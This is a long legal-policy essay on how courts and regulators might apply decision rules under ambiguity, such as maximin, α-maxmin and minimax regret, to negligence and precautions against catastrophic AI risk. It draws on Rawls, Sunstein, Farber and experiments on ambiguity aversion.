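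- The people choosing cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
- They care little, if at all, for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the rule worked best when all of these conditions held to the highest degree. Following it is then easy to defend, since people who didn't would be risking disaster for something they don't much want.

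The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied this reasoning to the environment in 2006. He wanted to rescue the precautionary principle. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) describes the strong form of this principle as requiring serious measures against any serious harm that nobody can rule out. Gardiner's example offers two options. One will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each result is, most people would give up the extra $50 to avoid the chance of being shot.

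Gardiner argued that climate change meets Rawls's conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the harm may be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. He made a similar case about genetically modified crops. He also counted only "realistic" outcomes. Without that threshold, anyone could block a project by imagining a disaster it might cause.

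*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that his principle does not match people's intuitions about precaution. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation that together match those intuitions better, and argues that these practices cannot be ranked as stronger or weaker versions of one principle. If that is right, a court that adopted maximin would have to defend it on its merits rather than present it as what everyone already means by being careful.

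The social theorist Jon Elster supported maximin for decisions about nuclear power. He thought people facing true ambiguity should act "as if the worst that can happen is bound to happen," provided that the options have the same best outcome. This condition serves the same purpose as Rawls's condition about gains, because someone who avoids the worst case then gives up nothing in the best case.

The philosopher Buchak gives a different reason for caution when people decide for others. Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ in how heavily they weigh bad outcomes. Suppose a law career has a 99% chance of success and a music career has a 10% chance, but success in music would be worth ten times as much. Music is slightly better on average, by 1 to 0.99. A cautious person might instead weight each success by the square of its probability, which makes law better by 0.98 to 0.1. Both choices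 are reasonable. When officials don't know how cautious the people affected are, Buchak argues, they should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be.

This argument suits a negligence case, since the railway's neighbors never chose to live with its sparks. It also gives good outcomes some weight instead of considering only the worst case, so they can outweigh bad ones if they are good enough. But the calculation requires a probability for each outcome, so it supports caution about risk and does not explain what to do when the probabilities are unknown.

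### Tokson's application to AI

Tokson considers AI "a prime example" of a technology that calls for maximin. Its future is uncertain, and he reports that most AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. When the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", he prefers meaningful regulation to waiting for better estimates. He called SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, a small step in the right direction.

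Other surveys have produced lower figures. The LEAP panel's median estimate, if AI progress is slow, was a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. The skeptics surveyed in 2023 put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. Tokson could answer that both risks are nontrivial when the loss is so large, and most people would probably agree, at least about the 2% figure.

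The rule itself poses a greater difficulty. Tokson concludes that under maximin, regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk." But basic safety requirements, like spark arresters, might make a catastrophe less likely without making it impossible. The worst outcome with them is still a catastrophe, so strict maximin gives no reason to adopt them.

Maxmin expected utility does support the requirements if they would lower the highest credible chance of catastrophe by enough to justify the burdens they impose. Tokson probably means something closer to this, because he accepts that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the benefits it impedes outweigh the harms, and that comparison considers more than the worst outcome. But if his argument depends on maxmin expected utility, its supporters have to say how high the credible estimates go and how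 far a safeguard would lower them, which they can't do just by pointing out that extinction is the worst possible outcome.

### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein discusses four objections to using maximin under ambiguity. He rejects two of them and partly accepts the others.

One objection is that the argument is trivial. If people can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for a dollar, they obviously should, and no theory of justice is needed to show it. Sunstein largely agrees. Real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices. Eliminating the worst case for climate change would require enormous immediate spending and would probably increase unemployment and poverty. Eliminating it for pandemics might require people to stay at home indefinitely. Maximin would make a difference in such cases only if its defenders dropped the condition that people care little for the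 gains they give up. Sunstein thinks the argument for the rule would then be far from obvious.

When Rawls first published his theory, economists also objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires the second option because its worst outcome is slightly better, but hardly anyone would choose it.

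Sunstein considers this objection mistaken, because the example supplies exact probabilities and maximin is meant for cases without any. He accepts that a version of the objection holds under bounded ambiguity. If people know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, a strict follower of maximin would still pay almost anything to eliminate it. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility would avoid this problem by treating the chance as 0.05% and spending accordingly. Sunstein's reply to the economists therefore defends maximin only where people know almost nothing about the probabilities.

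Friedman and Savage would object that there are no unquantifiable risks, because people's choices reveal a probability for every event. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' behavior around cars and strangers also reveals probabilities of a sort, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. He asks whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and on what basis anyone could choose. He concludes that ambiguity is real even though people can always produce a number.

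The Labrador example is a good answer to Friedman's claim about what choices show, but a weaker one to Phillips-Robins's argument that agencies have to act on something and should therefore use the best number available. A regulator could agree that little evidence supports the 20% figure and still doubt that treating the worst outcome as certain is an improvement.

The last objection is that pure ambiguity hardly ever occurs. Sunstein accepts this, since regulators can usually find frequencies, make a defensible judgment, or at least give a range, such as a chance of catastrophe above 1% but below 5%. He replies only that exotic cases do arise and that "we are living with some of them."

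AI may be a case of nearly pure ambiguity. At the summit for AI safety leaders, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, close to the 1% to 99% range that Sunstein describes in those terms. But the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Although that range is wide, it contains information that a court using maximin would have to ignore.

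### When Sunstein would use maximin

Sunstein thinks regulators can often decide whether to follow maximin by comparing payoffs, even without probabilities. They need to know how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they would lose by avoiding it.

Suppose a new technology would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst, while a ban would bring neither. Maximin requires a ban. But a country can easily absorb a $10 million loss, and a ban would give up the chance of gaining $2 billion a year. Sunstein would let the technology go ahead. When the downsides are about equal and one option has a far better upside, he would even accept maximax, the opposite rule, under which people choose the option with the best possible outcome. If the worst case were a matter of life and death and the best case only slightly better than the alternative,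 he would follow maximin.

He also considers a society that follows maximin repeatedly. Suppose it faces twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and twenty lesser hazards, some of them extremely bad and 90% likely. It can eliminate any of these, but each costs a lot. Under maximin it would spend its money on the possible catastrophes first, and after preventing even one, it might have nothing left for the hazards that will almost certainly happen. A government working from the Delphi study's list of 24 kinds of AI risk could end up in this position, especially if it tried to eliminate the worst case for each.

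Sunstein's view seems to have softened over time. The abstract of Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy," because it is likely to reduce well-being. It lists four situations in which the rule is attractive:

- The worst case is very bad and fairly probable.
- The worst case is very improbable but so bad that preventing it is still worth the expected cost.
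- Very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, a pattern known as a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two situations, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precaution, so maximin adds little. The 2024 essay concentrates on the last, where Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the options' gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cost too much. He admits that no simple rule covers the hardest cases. But where a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise, he considers strong protective measures reasonable. He writes that they will help people sleep at night, and he accepts that society may end up taking too many precautions.

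These positions are mostly consistent, because the 2020 conclusion covers regulation in general and the 2024 one covers a rare kind of case. They differ in how much Sunstein worries about overreacting. "So be it" is hard to reconcile with his example of the society that spends everything on preventing catastrophes of unknown probability. It is easier to accept for a single precaution with a known and affordable price, the kind a negligence plaintiff usually says the defendant should have taken.

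Neither paper fits well with Tokson's statement that policymakers can "maximize welfare" by following maximin whenever a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Sunstein would also weigh the regulation's costs and the technology's potential benefits.

### Precautions have worst cases too

Every argument for maximin depends on people being able to tell which option is the safe one. Sunstein questioned this in an article published by the Cato Institute. His main objection to the precautionary principle was that it gives no guidance, because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries risks, and the principle therefore forbids them all.

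Maximin can support conflicting energy policies, depending on which worst case is considered. In *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power* (1979), Elster took the worst consequence of nuclear power to be worse than that of fossil fuels, so maximin favored fossil fuels. Gardiner later used the same rule to argue for cutting emissions, most of which come from fossil fuels. Each applied the rule correctly to the worst case he had in mind. Sunstein remarks that nuclear power and genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as examples, which should make people cautious about choosing the next example.

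Precaution about AI could delay medical progress. Rowell, in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, observes that scholars have written a great deal about managing catastrophes but have no comparable literature on "miracles," such as curing cancer or eradicating mosquito-borne diseases. If a safety rule delayed a cancer cure by five years, many people would die who could have lived. Those patients would regard going without the cure as the worst thing that could happen to them, although someone who classes the cure as a gain might say that society can do without it and that Rawls's condition still holds.

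A precaution may also let a less careful developer take the lead. The R Street Institute (2023) notes that some analysts of global AI risk mainly fear that the United States will fall behind rivals such as China, while others fear AI systems that escape human control. Both could happen if a precaution slows the most careful developers and a rival that skips it builds the dangerous system first. The worst outcome is then the same catastrophe with or without the precaution, so maximin gives no basis for choosing between the two options except their cost.

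This objection is stronger against more demanding precautions. A pause of several years might change which company or country is ahead, but a $1 million safeguard at a company that spends billions would not, so a developer could not plausibly justify skipping a cheap test by saying that it was protecting the world from its competitors.

Supporters of precaution can also reply that regulation is rarely a complete ban, and that a government could relax the rules if it needed advanced AI to fight a pandemic or deflect an asteroid. There is a strong reason to treat extinction differently from a delay, because people can speed up later if they have been too careful but can't undo an extinction. The argument is less persuasive for smaller disasters, because the deaths of patients during a delay are also permanent, and a rival's lead may be hard to reverse.

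*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats a regulation as a technology, with benefits and harms that nobody fully knows at the start. Companies may evade a rule or campaign against it, and an emerging technology may have extremely good or extremely bad outcomes. The paper recommends that agencies regularly review their rules and change them as they learn. This reduces the harm from guarding against the wrong worst case, but only for a body that can revise its decision. A court in a negligence case, by contrast, judges a single past choice, usually after the harm has happened.

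### Which estimates are credible

A court can apply maxmin expected utility when both taking and omitting a precaution could turn out badly, by comparing the worst expected result of each option. The answer then depends on which probabilities the court includes in the set C.

Suppose a precaution would cost $5 billion and halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster. Ninety-nine experts put that chance at 1%, and one puts it at 20%. At the mean estimate of 1.19%, the precaution would reduce the expected loss by about $600 million, which is less than its price, so omitting it is not a breach. But if the court admits all 100 estimates and uses maxmin expected utility, the worst expected cost is $20 billion without the precaution and $15 billion with it, including its price, so omitting it is a breach. If the court excludes the one high estimate, the worst expected cost is $1 billion without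 the precaution and $5.5 billion with it, and the defendant wins.

Once the court admits the 20% estimate, the other experts have no effect on the result, whether there are ninety-nine of them or 9,999. The arithmetic mean also gives extra influence to high estimates, but that influence shrinks as more experts disagree with them. The α-maxmin rule reduces the problem by also giving some weight to the best case, though the most extreme estimates still set both ends of the range.

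Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that anyone who obeys the axioms acts as if they had some set C of probability distributions, which an observer could work out from their choices. But two people with the same evidence can have different sets, so the theorem does not help a court choose one. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention statistical problems where C is the list of distributions that could be correct. We can write such a list for an urn of 100 balls, but we have nothing comparable for AI.

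Gardiner's "realistic" and Tokson's "nontrivial" are meant to define what belongs in the set, but neither specifies a probability threshold. Both terms also create a tension in the argument for maximin, because its defenders say that nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe but must also judge it probable enough to take seriously. They can consistently do both if the judgment is rough. For example, someone might be confident that the probability of a danger exceeds one in a million without knowing by how much. But they could then use that lower bound under maxmin expected utility, whereas maximin would ignore it.

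A court could set the limits by how many experts hold a view. At the AI safety summit, the highest answer was 95%, and the middle half of the answers went up to 50%. A court would therefore act on a figure almost twice as high if it admitted every answer as it would if it admitted only the middle half. It would also have to decide which experts to count, since a different group would produce a different middle half.

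The court could instead admit only estimates with a sound basis, such as records of past cases or a tested physical model. Estimates of asteroid strikes would qualify, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no estimate of AI catastrophe would. Excluding all of those estimates would leave the court with no basis for ruling out any probability, and if C contains every probability, maxmin expected utility becomes maximin. The court would have to either fall back on the burden of proof, which means treating P as zero, or act as if the worst were certain.

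The parties would soon learn to use the rule. A plaintiff would need only one admissible expert with a very high estimate of the danger. The defendant could respond with an expert who thought the precaution might backfire, perhaps by helping a careless rival, and whose estimate would set the worst case for taking the precaution. Neither side would benefit from calling a moderate expert. Further testimony could widen the set of estimates, but it could narrow the set only by persuading the judge to exclude an estimate already in evidence.

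## Rules that weigh the worst case against the best

A rule that considers only the worst case can give one alarmed expert more influence than ninety-nine moderate ones. Some rules reduce that influence by also counting the best case. A court doesn't need any of these rules if every credible estimate leads to the same decision.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that nearly all researchers reject dominated options. An option is dominated if another does at least as well whatever the facts turn out to be, and better in at least one case. Researchers disagree about how to choose among the remaining options, and Dominitz and Manski think there is no single best way, only "reasonable" ones.

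### Break-even analysis

Comparing P with the break-even probability is a way to look for dominated options. If a precaution is worth its cost on every credible estimate of P, taking it dominates leaving it out.

Regulators make the same comparison in dollars. In *Nonquantifiable*, Sunstein (2013) describes how, when agencies cannot measure a rule's benefits, they ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the cost. He finds this most useful when the agency knows an upper or lower bound on the benefits. In one example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits fall, but the agency should adopt the rule because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost.

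Break-even analysis fails when the break-even point lies inside the range of possible benefits. If the benefits of the cybersecurity rule could be as low as $50 million, the agency might lose $50 million or gain $4.9 billion. Many people would still adopt the rule, but only because they weigh the large gain against the small loss, which the method doesn't do. Sunstein's own example of failure is a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

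In a negligence trial, break-even analysis has the advantage of giving the defendant notice. The developer with the $1 million safeguard against a $100 billion loss could work out the break-even probability before releasing its model. If the loss could be anywhere between $1 billion and $100 billion, the break-even probability is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, and a P above one in 1,000 justifies the safeguard for any loss in that range. When estimates of P fall both above and below the break-even probability and the jury can't choose between them, the burden of proof favors the developer.

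### Hurwicz's rule

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for people with too little evidence to assign any probabilities. They give one weight to an option's best outcome and the rest to its worst, and choose the option with the highest weighted average. The α-maxmin rule does the same with expected values. It gives the value of an option f as

V(f) = α × min_{P ∈ C} E_P[ u(f) ] + (1 − α) × max_{P ∈ C} E_P[ u(f) ].

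As in maxmin expected utility, C is the set of credible probabilities and u is the utility of each outcome. α is the weight on the worst case, though some accounts of Hurwicz's rule give the weight on the best case instead. When α is 1, only the worst case counts, and the rule is the same as maxmin expected utility.

The table gives α-maxmin results for both versions of the railway case, using the same ranges as before. Each figure is a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected yearly cost, including the price of the arresters when the railway installs them.

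| α | Untried arresters, known danger | Proven arresters, uncertain danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $95,000 with, $100,000 without: install | $105,000 with, $90,000 without: leave out |
| 0.5 | $105,000 with, $100,000 without: leave out | $105,000 with, $100,000 without: leave out |
| 0.75 | $115,000 with, $100,000 without: leave out | $105,000 with, $110,000 without: install |

A more pessimistic court would therefore require the proven arresters but not the untried ones, and a more optimistic court would do the reverse. α applies to whichever estimate is worst for the option, so it isn't a probability, although it looks like one. Suppose the unknown urn holds between 25 and 75 black balls and a winning bet pays $10. If α is 0.75, a bet on either black or red is worth $3.75, less than a bet on the known urn, which is worth $5. This is the pattern Ellsberg described.

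Hurwicz also proved that a few plausible conditions force people to ignore everything between the best and worst cases. Suppose nobody knows which of three situations is the real one. Bet A pays $10 in one of them and nothing in the other two, while bet B pays $10 in two and nothing in the third. B seems better, but the proof makes them equal:

1. With no probabilities, it shouldn't matter which situations carry which payoffs. We can therefore let A lose in the first two situations and B win in those same two.
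2. Neither bet now distinguishes between the first two situations, so we can treat them as one.
3. Each bet now wins in one situation and loses in the other, so the two are equally good.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a blog post with a simplified proof, points out that these conditions are close to contradictory. We could instead arrange the payoffs so that B wins wherever A does and in one more situation. Anyone who prefers B for that reason has to give up one of the conditions. The post concludes that looking only at the two extremes is too restrictive.

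A court would have the same problem with expert witnesses. In the earlier example, a $5 billion precaution would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster. Ninety-nine experts put that chance at 1%, and one puts it at 20%. If α is 0.5, the court treats the chance as 10.5%. Halving it is then worth $5.25 billion, so omitting the precaution is a breach. The result would be the same if only one expert had given each estimate.

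Farber discusses a variant that also counts the expected value of the better-understood middle of the range. If the court gave half the weight to the middle, where the estimate is 1%, and a quarter to each extreme, it would treat the chance as 5.75%. The precaution would be worth about $2.9 billion, and the defendant would win. But this works only if people know the middle fairly well. In the 2023 project on AI, the participants formed two camps with little agreement in between, so there was little basis for giving the middle extra weight.

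### Farber's proposal for regulators

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, recommends α-maxmin to regulators as a more flexible version of the precautionary principle. An official would have to answer three questions:

1. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider?
2. What is the worst outcome worth considering?
3. How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing them?

Farber thinks politicians and the public can understand these questions, and that asking them openly leaves value judgments to officials instead of hiding them in experts' calculations. In *Comment on "Uncertainty"*, Gordon Woo, who studies catastrophes at a risk-modeling company, also favors this openness and sees practical merit in a method that makes the benefits lost to precaution explicit and measurable.

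In Farber's main example, one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion from a decision and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. Suppose a rule costing $5 billion would prevent the harm entirely. For an official who isn't averse to risk, the cost of doing nothing is

α × $10 billion + (1 − α) × $1 billion.

If α is 0.25, this comes to $3.25 billion and the rule isn't worth its cost. If α is 0.75, it comes to $7.75 billion and the rule is worth having. The rule breaks even when α is 4/9, or about 0.44. Neither model shows whether the official's α should be above or below that.

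Sometimes α hardly matters. Farber imagines climate change destroying $1,000 trillion in the worst case and producing a $1 trillion benefit in the best. Even with α at only 0.01, doing nothing costs about $9 trillion. Farber concludes that the case for serious spending on climate change holds even for someone quite optimistic. But this result depends almost entirely on the choice of worst case, and a similar calculation for AI would give a similar result for anyone who considers extinction plausible.

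The climate calculation also includes no probability for the collapse, so it measures the value of removing the danger completely. Like maximin, it assigns no value to a safeguard that only makes a disaster less likely. To value such a safeguard, a court would have to use expected losses, as in the two-model example, and would again need estimates of P.

The rule is less cautious when a technology could do a lot of good. Farber thinks it would probably not justify stopping research on nanotechnology, which might lead to cancer treatments and cheap clean water. Until more is known about the risks, though, it would support limits on uses that could expose the public. Advanced AI also has a very good best case, so a defendant could use α-maxmin to argue against a precaution that would delay it.

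### Minimizing regret

Minimax regret uses the range of estimates without requiring anyone to choose a weight. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best achievable result, given what turns out to be true. The decision-maker chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose the precaution that halves the chance of a $100 billion disaster costs $8 billion, and the chance without it is either 1% or 20%. The table shows each option's expected cost, with its regret in parentheses.

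| | Chance is 1% | Chance is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the precaution | $1 billion ($0) | $20 billion ($2 billion) | $2 billion |
| Take the precaution | $8.5 billion ($7.5 billion) | $18 billion ($0) | $7.5 billion |

Minimax regret favors omitting the precaution, so there is no breach. Maxmin expected utility favors taking it, because $18 billion is less than $20 billion. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, although the two rules agree only in special cases.

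Climate economists use minimax regret to compare policies when their models disagree. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes worst-case decisions as often too conservative and minimax regret as another option. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks policies by their largest regret across 100 model structures assembled from published research. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each structure but assigns no probabilities to the structures.

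The rule is less neutral than it appears. With two options and two estimates, it always gives the same answer as treating the estimates as equally likely. Here that means a 10.5% chance of disaster, which makes the precaution worth $5.25 billion, less than its price. Adding ninety-eight more experts who say 1% would not change this result, because the rule uses only the highest and lowest estimates.

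A problem that would cause more trouble in court is that omission can beat each of two precautions separately but lose when the court considers both. Suppose another precaution would remove the danger entirely for $12 billion. Omission beats this precaution alone, as it beat the half-measure, with a largest regret of $8 billion against $11 billion. But when the court compares all three options, omission's largest regret is $8 billion and that of the $8 billion half-measure is still $7.5 billion, so the half-measure wins. A plaintiff could therefore win by telling the court about a second precaution that the rule would not have required. A developer could not know what the rule required without guessing which precautions the plaintiff's lawyers would later think of.

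### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, developed robust decision making for problems with many more unknowns than this. It is a method for finding a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best for any of them. In *Astrolabes for the Anthropocene*, Stanley (2025) explains this and related methods to lawyers, few of whom seem to know about them.

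Analysts first list the unknowns, the available policies, the ways a policy might affect the result, and the measures of success. They then run a computer model for each combination of policy and possible future, sometimes hundreds of thousands of times. They search the results for the conditions under which a policy fails, change the policy to handle them, and run the model again.

For the railway, the unknowns might include how dry the summers will be and how well the arresters work. The policies might include installing arresters, clearing brush beside the track and running slower trains. The analysis might show that arresters alone fail only in very dry summers, and that clearing brush in those summers solves the problem. This would help the railway more than a best guess of 15 percentage points, because the railway would know what to do if the guess were wrong.

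Analysts still have to decide what counts as doing well. Some measure regret, while others count the futures in which a policy meets a minimum standard, such as a limit on the number of fires. That count depends on which futures they put into the model, and an analyst who included twice as many dry summers could rank a different policy first. The choice of futures can therefore introduce the weights that the method was supposed to avoid, and a jury is less likely to notice them there. The method also needs some account of how a safeguard affects the result. Analysts can test several contradictory accounts, but for AI catastrophe they would have little evidence for any of them.

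Stanley writes mainly about regulators, and warns that a court reviewing their decisions might dismiss such an analysis as a "crystal ball inquiry." He also thinks standards of proof such as "more likely than not" are useless for decisions about a deeply uncertain future. A negligence plaintiff has to meet that standard, but can use it to prove facts about the past. A jury can decide whether a developer examined how its safeguards might fail, what it found and whether it ignored the results. The plaintiff would still have to show that a proper analysis would have led a reasonable developer to add the missing safeguard.

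Robust decision making is therefore more useful to a court as evidence of a developer's care than as a test of breach. But a developer that looks for failures also creates evidence that future plaintiffs could use against it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects the threat of liability to discourage AI companies from investigating and disclosing new risks. If a court examined only what a developer had found, developers would have even less reason to investigate, so the court would also have to ask what the developer should have looked for.

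### Who would choose α

Under α-maxmin, leaving out the proven arresters is a breach if α is above 0.625. The railway could not have known in advance which value of α the court would choose, and the same problem arises with θ in Franzoni's model.

Negligence defendants always face some of this uncertainty, because a jury decides after the accident what reasonable care required. A railway can usually learn something about reasonable care from other railways' practices and earlier cases, but it could not learn from them whether α was 0.6 or 0.65. The jurors would also choose α knowing that there had been a fire, which could make the worst case seem to deserve more weight than it did beforehand. Choosing α this way would be unfair to the defendant unless every reasonable value gave the same result.

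A court could find a breach only if the precaution was worth taking at every α between, say, 0.3 and 0.7. This rule fits Dominitz and Manski's view that there are several reasonable ways to choose. It would give defendants fair warning but hurt victims, because omitting the proven arresters would no longer be a breach. Someone would also have to choose the limits of the range for α.

If a judge set α as a matter of law and higher courts approved it, later defendants would know the standard, though the first would not. A legislature could announce a value in advance for everyone. For agencies, Farber suggests that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews their rules, could publish benchmark values of α and check whether agencies had good reasons to depart from them. He adds that evidence about how people respond to ambiguity might help narrow the choice of α.

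A fixed α also has drawbacks. On the account Farber follows, the weight can depend on how serious the threat is and on any hunch about which estimate is more plausible, and a single statutory number could not adjust for either. It would also settle only the last of Farber's three questions. A developer that knew α would be 0.6 would still not know which experts the court would use for the best and worst cases. When estimates are as far apart as those for AI, the choice of experts could matter more than α.

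Stanley suggests that officials using these methods write down, before they act, what would count as failure and how they will compare the options. A developer could do the same and include its own α. The record would solve the problem of notice, but the developer would be setting the standard for its own conduct, and a jury would have to decide whether that standard was reasonable.

Other recent legal work tries to avoid the calculation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a principle of Sunstein's against catastrophic risks would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability but would let plaintiffs reach a jury without further evidence of breach when an AI model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people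 could legitimately expect. Reaching the jury would then require neither proof of P nor a choice of α. The jury would still have to decide whether the developer had been careless, and the model's behavior might be weak evidence of whether a particular safeguard was worth its cost.

Ramakrishnan also thinks liability after the fact is not enough by itself, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work in advance. Such a body would be better placed than a jury to set α, because it could announce the value before a developer had to act and change it for future cases without making anyone liable for past conduct.

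## Whether people really avoid unknown probabilities

Farber suggests that evidence about how people respond to ambiguity could help officials choose α, and Franzoni's premium depends on how much victims dislike ambiguity. Both assume that people have a fairly stable attitude toward ambiguity that researchers can measure. If that attitude changes with how researchers ask about it, there is no clear preference for the law to reflect.

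Researchers have repeated Ellsberg's experiment many times, and on average slightly more than half of participants are ambiguity averse. Weisbach notes that the pattern appears in students and nonstudents, people outside the West, children and even monkeys. But the economist Stefan Trautmann concluded that the evidence has serious problems. His 2015 review with van de Kuilen, *Ambiguity attitudes*, found mixed results on what causes the aversion and whether it predicts behavior outside the laboratory.

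### Asking the same person twice

People do not consistently avoid unknown probabilities. According to Weisbach, when the same people took part in two versions of Ellsberg's experiment, only about 12% were ambiguity averse. About 26% disliked risk but not ambiguity, and more than 60% chose almost at random. The figures appear to come from Stahl's *Heterogeneity of Ambiguity Preferences* (2014), which reports that the vast majority of participants were not significantly ambiguity averse.

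This counts against the claim that most people have a settled preference for known odds. It doesn't show that most people are neutral, though, because someone who chooses at random may have no clear attitude. Random choices can also make aversion look more common than it is. Someone who picks between two urns by tossing a coin will pick the one with known odds half the time, and in a study with only one choice, that person would then look ambiguity averse.

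Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, used a stricter test. Their decks held a known number of red cards, and the remaining cards were black or white in unknown proportions. Participants chose between betting on red and betting on black. The experimenters varied the share of red cards to find where each person switched, then repeated the procedure with a choice between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white."

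Someone who thinks black and white are equally likely should switch bets in both comparisons when a third of the cards are red. An ambiguity-averse person will still bet on red in one comparison when slightly less than a third are red, and will still bet on "black or white," which has known odds, in the other when slightly more than a third are red. Binmore and colleagues counted people as strongly ambiguity averse only if they did both.

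By this standard, participants showed only modest aversion. The theory that people treat black and white as equally likely predicted the choices best. In the model that fitted the London results, participants roughly followed that theory but made the ambiguity-averse mistake 20% of the time when it was possible, and the opposite mistake 10% of the time. If the experimenters had looked only at the bets on a single color, they would have classed between 53% and 73% of the results as strongly ambiguity averse, depending on the version of the experiment.

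They also tried to prevent suspicion by having participants watch an experimenter count out the cards for a practice bet and put them through a shuffling machine. People who suspect a trick have a good reason to avoid the unknown cards even if they don't mind ambiguity, so some of the aversion in other experiments may be distrust. Such distrust would be a mistake in an honest laboratory, but it isn't necessarily one elsewhere, since a company may know things about its product that it hasn't told the neighbors.

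Binmore and colleagues found little support for Hurwicz's rule, though they had hoped it would explain the choices. The exception was when the rule gave the best and worst cases about equal weight, which in this experiment produces the same answers as treating black and white as equally likely. A legislature that used these results to set α would choose about 0.5. At that value, the railway could leave out both the untried and the proven spark arresters.

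The way experimenters pay participants may hide some aversion. They often pay for one decision chosen at random, so a participant who bets on black in one round and white in another can cancel out some of the ambiguity. *Randomize at your own Risk* found that about half of ambiguity-averse participants treated their choices as a single problem, which makes this hedging possible. Binmore and colleagues, who had the same worry, removed the easiest way to hedge from the third version of their experiment and still found only slight aversion.

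Other evidence suggests that some people do have a lasting attitude toward ambiguity. In *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency* (Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues, 2016), 28% of participants were highly inconsistent and about as many were highly consistent. Ambiguity seeking was much more common among the inconsistent participants, so some of this behavior may be error. Researchers who surveyed a broad sample of the public in six waves found that attitudes differed greatly between people but were stable over time and largely the same for financial markets and climate change. The sample divided into four groups of roughly similar size: nearly neutral, ambiguity averse, ambiguity seeking and erratic.

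People who call ambiguity aversion a preference can cite the averse group as evidence. But a court that wanted to respect the public's attitude would not find a single one, because other groups wanted something else. Buchak argues for assuming that people are as cautious as is reasonable. If her argument applies to ambiguity as well as risk, it would favor the averse group's attitude.

### Unlikely losses

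Ellsberg's players had a roughly even chance of winning a prize, whereas a catastrophe is an unlikely loss. Weisbach reports that ambiguity aversion is missing, and sometimes reversed, when an event is unlikely or when people stand to lose something. But these are separate conditions, and Horovitz and Segal noted that most earlier experiments had found aversion when both are present, as they are in a catastrophe.

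In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) separately tested each combination of gains or losses with moderate or low odds. Each of their 501 participants started with €20 and picked a color before learning the rules. Some could then win €20 if a chip of their color was drawn from a bag of 100 chips, while others could lose €20. Nobody knew the mix of colors in the bag. The chance of drawing a participant's color was about 50% with two possible colors and about 10% with ten. Participants could choose instead to draw from a bag with exactly those odds. Nine more choices, in which the known odds varied, measured the strength of each person's preference.

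The table covers the 289 people who faced only gains or only losses.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Close to neutral | Chose the unknown bag, excluding neutral people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a gain | 39% | 63% | 15% |
| 50% chance of a loss | 48% | 78% | 65% |
| 10% chance of a gain | 58% | 70% | 71% |
| 10% chance of a loss | 63% | 67% | 28% |

Both sides can cite the last row. Most people facing an unlikely loss chose the unknown bag, and two-thirds were close to neutral, but 18 of the other 25 chose the known bag. The percentages also imply that 39 of the 48 nearly neutral people chose the unknown bag, so many of them may have slightly preferred it. The most likely explanation is that most people hardly mind ambiguity about an unlikely loss and a minority dislike it more strongly, though 25 people are too few to be sure. The published version has a milder title, *Ambiguity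 aversion is not universal* (2018).

If this is right, a court that charged the same ambiguity premium for every victim would overstate what most of them would pay to avoid ambiguity. Supporters of the premium could still ask the court to use an average across victims, counting those who are neutral toward ambiguity as zero.

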